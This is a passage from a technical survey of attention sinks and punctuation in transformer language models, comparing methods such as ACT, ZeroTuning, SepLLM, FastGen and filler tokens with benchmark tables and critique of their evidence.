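Llama-30B's average gain of 7.30 points is the most prominent result, but it is measured from a suspiciously low baseline. Without ACT, the model scored slightly below the 7-billion-parameter chat model and got only 55.4% on PIQA, where each question has two options. ACT may have corrected a problem with how that model handled the prompts. Llama2-13B-chat's average gain of 2.6 points came largely from one dataset, COPA, where accuracy rose by 12 points, while the other six improved by about one point on average.

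In open conversation, scored out of 10 on MT-Bench, the two Llama 2 models improved by 0.13 and 0.09.

Yu and colleagues ran two control experiments on MMLU. Moving attention the other way, from ordinary tokens to the sinks, lowered accuracy to 46.21%. This supports the claim that these heads attend too much to their sinks, though the heads had been chosen for ACT because reducing attention there helped. Sharing the freed weight equally among all tokens, instead of in proportion, gave 46.49%, no better than leaving the model alone. The benefit therefore depends on where the attention taken from punctuation goes.

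### Scaling the first token instead

Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*, ignored punctuation and adjusted only the first token. They multiply its weight a₀ by a factor γ and rescale the row:

a₀′ = γa₀ / D and aᵢ′ = aᵢ / D, where D = 1 + (γ − 1)a₀

As with ACT, the ordinary tokens' weights stay in the same proportion to one another. In the example row above, γ = 0.6 would lower the start token's weight from 0.50 to 0.375 and multiply every other weight by 1.25. With γ = 1.5, the start token's weight would rise to 0.60 and the others would be multiplied by 0.8. A given γ changes the other weights more when the first token already gets more attention, so a sink is a convenient place to make the adjustment.

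They compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without demonstrations. Accuracies are in percent, with averages recalculated from the individual scores:

| Test | Unmodified | ACT | ZeroTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 73.2 | 85.0 | 91.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 69.6 | 58.6 | 82.4 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 44.6 | 44.6 | 66.6 |
| Seven classification tests, average | 59.7 | 60.1 | 71.4 |
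| Seven multiple-choice tests, average | 58.8 | 59.2 | 61.5 |

ACT gave almost no overall gain on this newer model and lowered its BoolQ score by 11 points. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ACT, because Han and colleagues were promoting a rival method and calibrated ACT with 500 labelled samples, fewer than Yu and colleagues recommend. Still, it is plausible that ACT transfers poorly between models. Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that sinks arise through different mechanisms in different architectures, so a threshold and factor chosen on Llama 2 need not suit another model.

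Performance on SST-2 improved when the first token got more attention, while performance on BoolQ and LogiQA (logical reasoning) improved when it got less. Individual heads also differ in which change helps, and the mix varies by dataset. ZeroTuning therefore sorts heads by whether an increase helps or hurts, then scales only the larger group. The SST-2 result is evidence against the idea that sinks generally take too much attention, because the first token is the biggest sink.

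Han and colleagues attribute the improvement on SST-2 to the model attending more broadly to the input and less to single negative words. But the unmodified model also sometimes answered "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" were permitted, and raising γ turned some of these into correct answers. SUBJ has two classes, so its baseline accuracy of 44.6% also suggests invalid answers or a strong bias. Much of the gain seems to come from correcting the form of the output.

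ZeroTuning can also work without labels. The model's uncertainty about its next token, averaged over many inputs, tends to be lowest near the γ that gives the best accuracy. Choosing heads and γ to minimize this uncertainty raised the average on five tests from 59.0% to 67.0%, compared with 67.5% using labels. On a single input, low uncertainty can be misleading because the model may become more certain of a wrong answer.

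ZeroTuning also has limits. On SST-2 it corrected over 80% of the errors the model made with less than 50% confidence, but almost none of its high-confidence errors. Pushing γ toward zero sent the model into repetitive loops, and very large values made it neglect instructions. On BoolQ, a small fine-tuning run on the same 500 labelled examples reached 81.2%, close to ZeroTuning's 82.4%.

ACT needs the full matrix of attention weights, which fast attention software such as FlashAttention never writes out. ZeroTuning can work with this software because it can get a similar effect by scaling keys or queries.

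### Strengthening separators between images

Zhang and colleagues asked whether it is better to keep or disperse a model's attention sinks, and cited ACT as support for dispersing them. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for keeping them, based on models that take several images in one prompt. Most of these models use special tokens to mark where each image starts and ends, but LLaVA-OneVision uses ordinary newlines.

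In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the tokens of each image attended strongly to that image's delimiter. For tokens in the third image, the third delimiter's contribution (attention weight times value vector) was about 15 times the second's and 30 times the first's. This fits Zhang and colleagues' tagging account, but the evidence would be stronger if a check showed that the tag stays the same when the image changes.

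Lee and colleagues then multiplied the delimiters' representations by a factor above 1. Attention from the third image to the first two fell by about half, while attention within the third image barely changed. On the Mantis benchmark, accuracy changed as follows:

| Change to Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.91 |
| Remove the delimiters | 53.46 |
| Replace them with another special token | 53.92 |
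| Replace them and scale the replacement | 53.00 |
| Scale the first token instead | 60.37 |
| Scale the delimiters | 63.13 |

Scaling an arbitrary special token in the same place did not help, so the benefit depends on what the model learned to do with these delimiters. Most gains in other models were smaller, often under a point, and a few scores fell slightly. The effect was tiny in text-only tests. Accuracy on questions about multiple tables rose from 37.38% to 37.84% in Qwen2.5-3B. Lee and colleagues chose the settings using the test set, which could account for a gain of that size.

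### Punctuation and hallucinated objects

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Shukla and Kira (2026), in *SAGE*, use punctuation to decide when to check for this. Each time the model writes a punctuation mark or a conjunction such as "and", their method takes the nouns and adjectives since the last such token and compares two maps of the image. One shows where the new token attends, and the other shows which regions most affected the model's scores for those words. If the maps overlap by more than half, the method sharpens attention to the image, and otherwise it spreads attention more widely. (The algorithm uses a factor above 1 to sharpen and below 1 to spread, but the appendix lists the reverse.)

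Shukla and Kira's motive was that 88.4% of hallucinated objects appeared within five tokens after one of these marks. This figure means little without a base rate. If a mark came every eight tokens, five of the seven tokens between marks (71%) would fall within that range anyway. They also took the sinks from a fixed list of tokens instead of identifying them by measuring attention in each caption.

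A comparison of schedules is more convincing. With LLaVA-1.5, 21.3% of captions contained an invented object when the check ran at punctuation, compared with 39.4% when it ran every ten tokens. Punctuation seems to be a good point at which to check a finished phrase. But without the second map, 47.4% of captions contained an invented object, so most of the benefit comes from the comparison with the image.

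Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, went after a limitation that ACT and ZeroTuning share. Editing only the sink can't change how ordinary tokens compete with one another. Their method, SHRINK, edits every key. Let u be the sink's key scaled to length 1. Then

kⱼ′ = kⱼ − β(kⱼ · u)u

removes a fraction β of whatever part of token j's key lies along the sink's direction. Tokens differ in how large that part is, so their relative attention changes.

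To show that this direction matters, Zhu and colleagues copied the sink's key to another token, which raised the attention that token received in Qwen2.5-VL-3B from about 0.02% to at least 3%. Copying the sink's value had almost no effect. SHRINK raised average accuracy on nine image benchmarks by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but by less than one point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B. The scoring counted unfinished or ambiguous answers as wrong. LLaVA-OneVision began at 42.6% on VSR, a true-or-false test, so some of its gain probably came from giving clearer answers.

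### Why a cut can help when punctuation holds content

Pythia-2.8b lost accuracy when Tigges and colleagues replaced the activations at its commas with their average, yet ACT removes more than half the attention that flagged punctuation receives, and accuracy often rises. For Llama2-7B-chat, these results may conflict much less than they appear to. If the model's attention sinks after the start token are mainly the first period or newline of each prompt, ACT reduces attention to one mark that behaves much like the start token. ACT treats every unflagged period and comma as an ordinary token, so these marks gain attention, which would make the content stored there easier to read.

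Differences between heads probably explain some of the rest. Tigges and colleagues found heads that responded mainly to the commas, and ACT should reject such heads if weakening them hurts performance on its held-out test. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the start token may be essential to the model while some of the heads that attend to it are expendable. But Yu and colleagues didn't examine whether the heads ACT rejected were reading content from punctuation.

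The evidence for a division by layer is more indirect. Wong and colleagues found that some models, including Qwen3, turn certain low-content tokens into sinks only in the middle layers. In DeepSeek-14B, these tokens looked ordinary until layer 22, so they could have collected and passed on content before then. Some of these sinks last two layers and others last 22. *SAGE* (2026), a different paper from Shukla and Kira's, reports a division by depth for image tokens, with fixed sinks in the early and late layers and more response to the prompt in the middle. ACT edits nearly all layers, though, so a careful choice of layers can't explain its gains.

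The remaining possibility is that a period gets more attention than is needed to use its content. On MMLU, cutting its attention weight by 30% gave most of ACT's gain, cutting it by 60% gave slightly more, and cutting it by 90% gave only about half. We would expect this pattern if some of the attention were surplus and the rest useful, but the scores vary by less than 0.2 points. SHRINK offers a better test because it splits each key into a part along the sink's direction and a remainder. Removing only the first part from the keys of Pythia's commas, then checking whether the model still correctly predicts that John hates parties, would separate surplus attention from attention needed to use the commas' content.

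## Shrinking the key-value cache by keeping separators

ACT reduces attention to some separators but keeps every token in memory. Other methods save memory by keeping the separators in the KV cache and discarding most of the words between them.

In Llama-3-8B, each token adds a key and a value in all 32 layers. The attention heads in a layer share 8 sets of keys and values, each vector has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

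2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB per token

A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 13 GB. *AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rate for Llama-3.1-8B. At 128K tokens, that model's cache reaches 16 GiB, as much as its weights. The model reads the whole cache every time it generates a token, so a smaller cache also saves time.

If a comma held everything that later tokens needed from its clause, the rest of the clause could be deleted from the cache. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *SepLLM* on this idea. In attention maps of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on an arithmetic problem, they saw that commas and periods drew more attention than nouns and verbs, and inferred that these marks hold compressed information about the text before them. Attention sinks could produce the same maps, so the case for the method depends on how well the model performs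 after the other words are deleted.

### What SepLLM keeps

SepLLM lets each token attend only to the first three or four tokens in the text, which act as attention sinks, to every earlier separator, and to the n most recent tokens. The default list has nine separators, including the comma, period, colon and newline. A mask hides all other tokens, just as the causal mask hides later ones.

Take the sentence "The plot drags badly, but the cast shines." with one initial token and a very small window, made up of the current token and the two before it:

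| Current token | Initial token | Separators before the window | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| "badly" | "The" | none | "plot", "drags", "badly" |
| the comma | "The" | none | "drags", "badly", the comma |
| "cast" | "The" | the comma | "but", "the", "cast" |
| "shines" | "The" | the comma | "the", "cast", "shines" |
| the period | "The" | the comma | "cast", "shines", the period |

When the model processes "cast", it can no longer attend to "plot drags badly", and the comma is the only token left from which it can get the first clause's description of the plot. The comma can't attend to "plot" directly, but "drags" and "badly" can, so from the second layer on the comma can get information about "plot" through them. Real windows hold 64 tokens or more, enough for most commas to attend to their whole clause. During generation, software deletes a token's keys and values when the token leaves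 the window, unless it is a separator or an initial token.

### Scores without any training

Chen and colleagues first applied the mask to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it was. They gave it eight worked examples for GSM8K and five for MMLU, and compared SepLLM with StreamingLLM, the method by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones:

| Method | GSM8K (%) | Cache used (%) | MMLU (%) | Cache used (%) |
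|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 77.79 | 100 | 65.72 | 100 |
| SepLLM, n = 256 | 77.18 | 47.36 | 64.68 | 44.61 |
| StreamingLLM, n = 380 | 70.89 | 47.54 | 63.39 | 52.50 |
| StreamingLLM, n = 256 | 69.67 | 26.00 | 62.10 | 37.73 |

With about the same cache on GSM8K, keeping separators was worth six points more than keeping extra recent tokens. (The paper gives slightly different StreamingLLM figures in another comparison, but the gap stays above five points.)

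If 259 entries are 26% of the cache, the average context was about 1,000 tokens, and most of that was worked examples. GSM8K questions are only a few sentences long, so the question and most of the model's working would usually fit in the 256-token window, and SepLLM would mostly have discarded words from the examples. StreamingLLM lost most of the examples and still scored about 70%, so the separators recovered the seven or so points that the earlier examples contribute. This is much easier than preserving a fact that the answer depends on. The result resembles Bai and colleagues' finding that punctuation and common words, together with the labels, preserve much of the benefit of demonstrations.

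On MMLU, accuracy fell from 60.49% to 57.66% on humanities questions, but by no more than 0.3 points in the other three subject groups. The humanities group includes law questions with long case descriptions, some of which may not fit in the window, and this could explain the larger drop. Chen and colleagues did not break the scores down by length, so this explanation is a guess.

### Would any evenly spaced tokens do?

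SepLLM might do well simply because it keeps a thin sample of the earlier text. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a variant called FixLLM, which keeps every fourth or fifth token outside the window, whatever it happens to be:

| Tokens kept outside the window | GSM8K (%) | Cache used (%) | MMLU (%) | Cache used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fifth token | 70.43 | 45.64 | 62.33 | 50.20 |
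| Every fourth token | 72.71 | 49.08 | 62.91 | 53.32 |
| Separators | 77.18 | 47.36 | 64.68 | 44.61 |

Keeping every fourth token scored 4.5 points lower on GSM8K than keeping separators, even though it used slightly more cache. This is the paper's best evidence that separators are special, because the other comparisons can't rule out that the gain comes simply from keeping some sample of tokens.

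The comparison leaves open why separators are special. FixLLM keeps tokens at a fixed interval, so it mostly keeps words from arbitrary points in a clause. Keeping the last word before each separator would show whether the punctuation matters or only the position. Newlines and colons also mark the layout of the worked examples, so they may help for that reason rather than because they summarize sentences. And if Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses an early period or newline as a second attention sink, as LLaMA2-7B does, SepLLM would keep that sink and FixLLM would usually lose it. Adding one early period to FixLLM's cache would be an easy way to test this.

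A few types of separator account for most of the benefit. Keeping four common types instead of nine lowered the GSM8K score only from 77.18% to 76.68%, while the share of the cache in use fell from 47.36% to 37.92%. Keeping two types lowered the score to 70.66% and freed only another 1.5% of the cache. With no separators kept, the score was 68.84%.

Chen and colleagues also tried restricting 20 to 30 of the 32 heads to a sliding window and leaving the rest unchanged. MMLU accuracy was 24 to 29%, close to guessing. They attribute this to differences between heads, but they don't mention keeping the initial tokens for the restricted heads. If those heads lost their attention sinks, the collapse that Xiao and colleagues described would explain the scores, and we can learn little about separators from this baseline.

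### Training a model with the mask

A model trained with the mask from the start has to store information at separators, because later tokens can't attend to distant words. Its behavior is evidence of what transformers can learn to do, but weaker evidence of what ordinary models already do. The same is true of the summary tokens that some researchers train for this purpose.

Chen and colleagues trained versions of Pythia-160M on about 300 billion tokens. The most informative test is LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage and usually needs the whole passage to do it:

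| Model | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | Perplexity | Cache used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 33.28 | 34.83 | 100 |
| StreamingLLM, n = 64 | 26.74 | 44.03 | 15.28 |
| SepLLM, n = 64 | 28.97 | 40.08 | 25.40 |
| SepLLM, n = 64, full attention in first and last layers | 32.80 | 33.41 | 37.75 |
| SepLLM, n = 128 | 33.18 | 30.16 | 32.27 |

Adding separators raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and doubling the window then raised it by another 4.2. The table has no StreamingLLM model with a larger window, so it doesn't show whether filling the extra cache with recent tokens would have worked just as well. Some of the other tests don't distinguish between the models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, every version scored about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

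The mask cut training computation by 28% and made each step about 1.5 times faster. With n = 64, tokens could attend to 17% of the earlier text, compared with 6% without separators, so roughly one token in nine in the training data must be a separator. At that rate, keeping every separator in a 100,000-token text would take about 1.5 GB in Llama-3-8B, instead of 13 GB for the full cache.

Existing models can also adapt to the mask. After 200 steps of fine-tuning with it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77.63% on GSM8K, compared with 77.26% for the original. The base model rose from 54.44% to 55.95% after 500 steps. Chen and colleagues label only the SepLLM versions as fine-tuned, so the small gains may come from the extra training.

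### Streaming through four million tokens

In an endless conversation, even the separators eventually fill the memory. For this case SepLLM divides the cache into four parts, with a fixed limit c on the total:

1. The initial cache holds the first a tokens of the text.
2. The local window holds the w most recent tokens.
3. The past window takes the tokens that overflow from the local window.
4. The separator cache holds up to s older separators.

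When the total reaches c, SepLLM moves the separators in the past window to the separator cache and deletes everything else in the past window. The cache then shrinks to a + s + w entries and starts to fill again. Its average size over a long text is the midpoint between these two levels:

average size = (a + s + w + c) / 2

With a = 4, s = 64, w = 256 and c = 800, the average is 562 entries.

Chen and colleagues ran Llama-3 on up to four million tokens of books from the PG19 collection, with the cache limited to 324 entries. At four million tokens, perplexity was 36.1 for StreamingLLM, 34.5 for SepLLM with 32 stored separators and 33.9 for SepLLM with 64.

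In the test, the model keeps predicting normally after four million tokens, as StreamingLLM also does, but this doesn't show that it remembers the beginning of the text. Once the separator cache is full, some separators must be dropped too. If one token in nine is a separator, 64 of them reach back only about 600 tokens before the window, and anything older survives only if it had already passed into later tokens.

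The improvement over StreamingLLM also depends on the model. On 64,000 tokens with up to 800 cache entries, SepLLM lowered perplexity from 37.9 to 33.4 in Llama-3-8B but only from 15.9 to 15.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Generation with Llama-3-8B took 1,050 seconds using SepLLM, 1,096 using StreamingLLM and 3,381 using the full cache, so nearly all the speedup comes from having a small cache of any kind.

### Finding one fact in a long text

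A needle-in-a-haystack test can check whether a separator such as a comma preserves a particular detail. One sentence (the needle) is hidden in a long, unrelated text, and the model must answer a question about it. Chen and colleagues report that SepLLM retrieves the needle in most cases, even though it has discarded the needle's words, and conclude that the separators must have held the information.

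Their settings undermine that conclusion. The Llama-3-8B-Instruct version kept the 2,048 most recent tokens and used full attention in the first two and last two layers. Those four layers kept all the needle's words in the cache, so the model could read them directly. The smaller test on Pythia-160M had the same problem because it used full attention in the first and last layers.

*ChunkLLM* (Ouyang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested SepLLM with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond 12,000 tokens, SepLLM lost nearly all ability to find the needle. Its authors were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune SepLLM well, but the four layers of full attention in the original test may explain much of the difference between the results.

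They also ran LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were as follows:

| Method | Cache used (%) | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA | LCC (code) | Average of 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100 | 56.76 | 33.76 | 62.86 | 47.91 |
| SepLLM | 51.85 | 47.25 | 26.43 | 62.88 | 45.14 |
| StreamingLLM | 67.75 | 51.60 | 28.88 | 62.68 | 46.16 |
| SnapKV | 51.62 | 56.11 | 31.68 | 62.36 | 47.21 |
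| ChunkLLM | 52.10 | 55.61 | 31.09 | 62.72 | 47.67 |

SepLLM had the lowest average, and the ranking was the same on Llama-3.1-8B. The loss was largest on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents. Comparing SepLLM with StreamingLLM isn't fair because StreamingLLM used more cache, but SnapKV used almost the same amount as SepLLM and scored nine points higher on HotpotQA. But on ten short benchmarks, SepLLM averaged 75.15%, compared with 75.73% for the full cache. These results fit the interpretation of the GSM8K result above, that separators preserve enough of a worked example to show the model what to do but often lose the particular name or date that a question asks for.

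Code seems to be an exception, even though it depends on exact identifiers. LCC only requires predicting the next line of a program, and the recent code was apparently enough for that, since StreamingLLM did just as well without keeping separators. *VeriCache* (2026) describes a harder test that involves writing a long program, in which a model had to add a feature to a codebase of about 280,000 characters. The model wrote correct code with the full cache, but when KVzip, another token-dropping method, compressed the cache fourfold, the code went clearly wrong after about 200 lines. Less strict measures of quality did not reveal such failures. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on SepLLM, and there is little reason to expect it to do better.

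Tables are another likely weakness. In a row such as "48,24,72,", half the tokens may be commas, so dropping the numbers saves only half the memory, and the model then has to recover each number from the comma after it. In text with hardly any punctuation, the cache keeps almost nothing from before the window of recent tokens. One could insert separators, as Sun, Liu and colleagues do in *SepSeq* to help models concentrate their attention in long sequences of numbers. Ouyang and colleagues point out that periods also occur inside decimals and abbreviations. SepLLM keeps the entries for these periods even though they don't end a segment.

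### FastGen's punctuation policy

SepLLM applies one rule to every head. An earlier method, FastGen, by Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Tells You What to Discard*, chooses a rule for each head separately. It looks at how the head attends to the prompt, then picks the cheapest policy C that nearly reproduces its attention map A:

minimize memory(C), subject to |A − softmax(QK_Cᵀ)| ≤ 1 − T

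K_C contains only the keys that the policy keeps, and T is a target such as 0.98. FastGen first tries keeping only special tokens, such as the start token. If this doesn't meet the target, it adds punctuation, then the tokens with the most accumulated attention, then recent tokens, and finally keeps the full cache.

Ge and colleagues removed one policy at a time from a fine-tuned Llama 1 model with 65 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared its answers with those it gave with a full cache, so a win rate of 50% would mean no loss:

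| Policies available | Cache removed (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36.04 | 49.75 |
| All except punctuation | 34.23 | 49.56 |
| All except special tokens | 31.16 | 47.64 |
| All except recent tokens | 30.18 | 49.06 |
| All except most-attended tokens | 21.26 | 46.08 |

Punctuation contributed the least. Removing it reduced FastGen's memory savings by 1.8 points, and the change in win rate was too small to be meaningful on 805 prompts. Heads that need little besides punctuation are therefore rare. Like ACT, FastGen relies only on attention weights, which don't distinguish anchors from sinks.

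Later methods have mostly dropped the explicit list of punctuation. *ChampionKV* (2026) contrasts FastGen, which chooses among fixed strategies, with Ada-KV and HeadKV, which divide the memory among heads according to attention or each head's estimated importance.

### Separators as boundaries

Separators can also mark where to split the text, in which case they don't need to store information about it. SentenceKV splits the cache at punctuation, makes a compact representation of each sentence, and uses these to find the sentences that match the current query. The model then reads the keys and values of all the words in those sentences. This avoids SepLLM's main risk, but it requires keeping every word's keys and values somewhere.

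Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynSplit-KV*, compared several methods on LongBench with 10% of the cache in use. They reproduced SentenceKV's way of splitting but combined it with their own compression, so its score may not reflect the original method:

| Method | How it selects tokens | HotpotQA | LCC (code) | Average of 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | keeps all | 43.72 | 55.18 | 42.72 |
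| StreamingLLM | first and recent tokens | 22.25 | 42.18 | 31.60 |
| H2O | most accumulated attention | 23.80 | 41.36 | 32.32 |
| SentenceKV's splitting | blocks that end at punctuation | 19.77 | 44.61 | 31.64 |
| ChunkKV | fixed-length blocks | 37.40 | 39.51 | 36.63 |
| Quest | fixed-length blocks | 32.90 | 51.34 | 37.50 |
| DynSplit-KV | blocks that end at weighted delimiters | 42.01 | 54.92 | 42.64 |

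Cutting at every punctuation mark did worse on average than cutting at fixed intervals, the reverse of the FixLLM result. But in FixLLM, the token at the interval has to carry information by itself, whereas a fixed-length block keeps all its words. Uniform lengths may also make blocks easier to compare.

DynSplit-KV starts from a fixed target length and searches nearby for a good delimiter. It weights each delimiter by the attention of the next eight tokens, adding their attention to the last 128 tokens and subtracting their attention to anything earlier. The weights for a given delimiter differed by up to 54.5% between code and prose and up to 49.1% between models, although the paper's introduction gives 45% and 24%. Reversing the order of the weights lowered accuracy by up to 28.6% on some datasets, so the choice of delimiter matters. But the weight doesn't measure what a delimiter stores,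 and it may partly reflect attention sinks, because attention to the first token counts as attention to distant text.

In ChunkLLM, a small classifier learns to recognize the ends of sentences from the first layer's output, so it can tell a period that ends a sentence from a decimal point. The key at each boundary then helps determine which chunks the model reads. With about the same amount of cache in use, these chunks scored 87.78% on the needle test at 64,000 tokens, compared with 79.55% for fixed-length chunks. The boundary token seems to work well as an index to its sentence. ChunkLLM still stores every token's keys and values in a second cache, on the graphics processor or in ordinary memory, so the 52% in the LongBench table refers to what the model reads, not what the computer has to store. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that ChunkLLM handles tables and JSON poorly.

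### Choosing tokens by attention score

Most alternatives to SepLLM ignore the type of token and choose which tokens to keep by how much attention they receive. H2O adds up the attention each token has received so far. SnapKV keeps the earlier tokens that get the most attention from the last part of the prompt, which often contains the question. PyramidKV selects tokens in much the same way but gives lower layers more of the memory.

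Chen and colleagues compared these methods on GSM8K, with about 47% of the cache for each. Lenient scoring looks for the right number anywhere it can be extracted, while strict scoring also requires the expected answer format:

| Method | Lenient (%) | Strict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 77.79 | 77.26 |
| SepLLM | 77.18 | 77.18 |
| H2O | 76.27 | 75.06 |
| SnapKV | 76.50 | 73.62 |
| PyramidKV | 75.82 | 72.02 |

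GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the differences under lenient scoring are mostly small enough to be due to chance. Under strict scoring, SepLLM leads by two to five points, which suggests that its separators better preserve the answer format of the worked examples. That would be a narrower advantage than better reasoning.

SnapKV's lead on HotpotQA makes sense for the same reason. It uses the question to select which tokens to keep, while SepLLM keeps the same commas whatever the question is. The advantage could disappear if a user asks a second question about a different part of the text. Khalaf and colleagues identify this as the main way such methods fail, because a token that received little attention from the end of the prompt has already been discarded when a later query needs it. A cache of separators isn't selected to suit the first question, so it might hold up better over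 several questions, but none of these comparisons tests that.

Recent studies now mostly use baselines that don't rely on separators. *DropKV* (2026) reports average LongBench scores of 46.18 for SnapKV and 40.87 for StreamingLLM, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 10% of the cache. If one token in nine is a separator, SepLLM could hardly reach that budget without discarding some separators. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) compares H2O, SnapKV, StreamingLLM and several other methods on reasoning tasks, but lists none based on separators.

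*KVpop* (2026) trains a model to select which tokens to keep, and describes what the model kept from written-out reasoning. In later layers, the model tended to keep symbolic expressions, words for operations and discourse markers, and to drop many numbers and intermediate steps once it had used them. Some of the kept tokens connect or summarize parts of the argument, much as separators might. The description doesn't mention punctuation, but it is based on only a few examples, so it can't show that the learned policy ignores punctuation.

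The names of these methods can mislead. In AnchorKV, an "anchor" is a token whose key and value are stored exactly, as a reference for others. AnchorKV selects some anchors by attention score and others at random, and always includes the most recent tokens, without regard to punctuation. It approximates every other token's key with a scaled copy of the most similar anchor key, treats its value the same way, and adds a small correction for the tokens that matter most. No token is removed from the cache completely. With the cache at a twentieth of its original size, Llama-3.1-70B kept 99.3% of its score on RULER, compared with 86.8% for the strongest baseline.

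## Tokens added on purpose to collect content or absorb attention

A period in ordinary text ends a sentence, may hold a summary of it and may also absorb spare attention, so it is hard to tell which function explains a result. Some researchers therefore insert new tokens and try to give each one a single function, through training or by restricting what it can attend to.

### A marker at the end of every sentence

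Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, inserted a marker, usually `<seg>`, after the punctuation at the end of each sentence. A separate segmentation model found the sentence boundaries. In the prompting version, they put markers in the worked examples and the question without changing the model's weights, and the model continued the pattern in its answer. In the fine-tuning version, they added the marker to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B and trained the model on text that contained it.

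Prompting with markers changed accuracy as follows, in percent. MATH is a set of competition problems, and DROP asks questions about a passage.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4 → 70.0 | 73.9 → 81.7 | 53.3 → 54.3 | 38.1 → 50.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9 → 67.3 | 75.5 → 78.0 | 32.6 → 32.3 | 46.4 → 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.6 → 86.4 | 90.1 → 92.0 | 73.0 → 75.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 |
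| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 → 74.8 | 95.0 → 95.3 | 89.4 → 90.6 | 75.1 → 79.1 |

Some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers. The scoring required an exact match, and the models that Liu and colleagues ran themselves had no chat template, so a marker at the end of each example answer could help them stop in the right place. DeepSeek-V3 also scored 12.6 points below the much smaller Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, which looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of knowledge.

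For fine-tuning, they compared the markers with standard training and with ten "pause" tokens, which delay the answer but mark no boundaries:

| Fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.0 | 34.3 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 48.5 |
| Pause tokens | 56.1 | 35.7 | 75.4 | 33.5 | 56.0 |
| Sentence markers | 60.1 | 40.7 | 74.9 | 31.6 | 54.3 |

The markers beat standard training on every test, but the pause tokens did slightly better than the markers on GSM8K, MATH and DROP, so the gains on those three tests apparently don't depend on sentence boundaries.

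### Summaries, extra computation or clearer boundaries

A marker could store a summary of its sentence, give the model an extra position to compute in, or make the boundary easier to recognize. In controls run by Liu and colleagues, inserting the same number of markers at random positions helped a little, but much less than putting them at sentence ends. Inserting a marker every n tokens worked best when n was 32 to 64, about the length of a typical sentence, but still did worse than using the real boundaries. Extra positions alone therefore explain only a small part of the prompting gain, unless random markers also do harm by breaking up phrases.

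In that comparison, only distinctive markers, such as a bracketed word or four hash signs, beat the unmarked prompt on all three datasets. Extra periods and newlines gave mixed results, and plain words often did worse. This suggests that markers help by making boundaries clearer rather than by adding positions, since a plain word adds just as many.

The last token of each sentence also attended far more to the marker than to ordinary periods and newlines. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses markers to organize information, but an attention sink would produce the same pattern. They did not measure the value vectors or block attention to the markers.

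They argue that the benefit lies in step-by-step reasoning, because the fine-tuned model's MMLU score rose when it wrote out its reasoning (59.0% to 60.1%) but fell slightly when it answered directly (61.9% to 61.2%). However, the largest prompting gains came on DROP, where the models wrote no reasoning.

None of these controls distinguishes whether the markers help by summarizing sentences or by making their boundaries clearer, because both would work best at the end of a sentence. One way to test this would be to let each marker attend only to itself. The marker would still show where the sentence ends, but it could not collect anything from the sentence or compute anything about it.

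### Dots that add computation

Filler tokens are the clearest evidence that extra positions can help whatever the symbols mean. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a 34-million-parameter model on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short vectors of digits, and the model must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every coordinate, keeping only the last digit of each sum:

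xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10)

With 12 vectors, the model reached 100% accuracy when a row of dots came before the answer and 66% when it answered immediately. The dots allow a simple parallel method. In one layer, the model adds a different pair of vectors at each dot, and in the next it checks each dot's pair for a third vector that completes the sum. At the answer position, it then checks whether any dot has a match.

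Dots give a model more positions but no more layers, so they suit problems that split into independent parts. Training a model to use dots was also difficult. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without them. Dots helped only when the training data also included written solutions with the same parallel structure.

Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler, but newer ones do. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems answered without written reasoning. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) improved SmolLM2-1.7B by up to 12.4 points using ordinary characters, including periods and newlines, as filler. The best character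 and number varied by model. Filler worked much better just before "Answer:" than after it, where the model tended to continue the filler.

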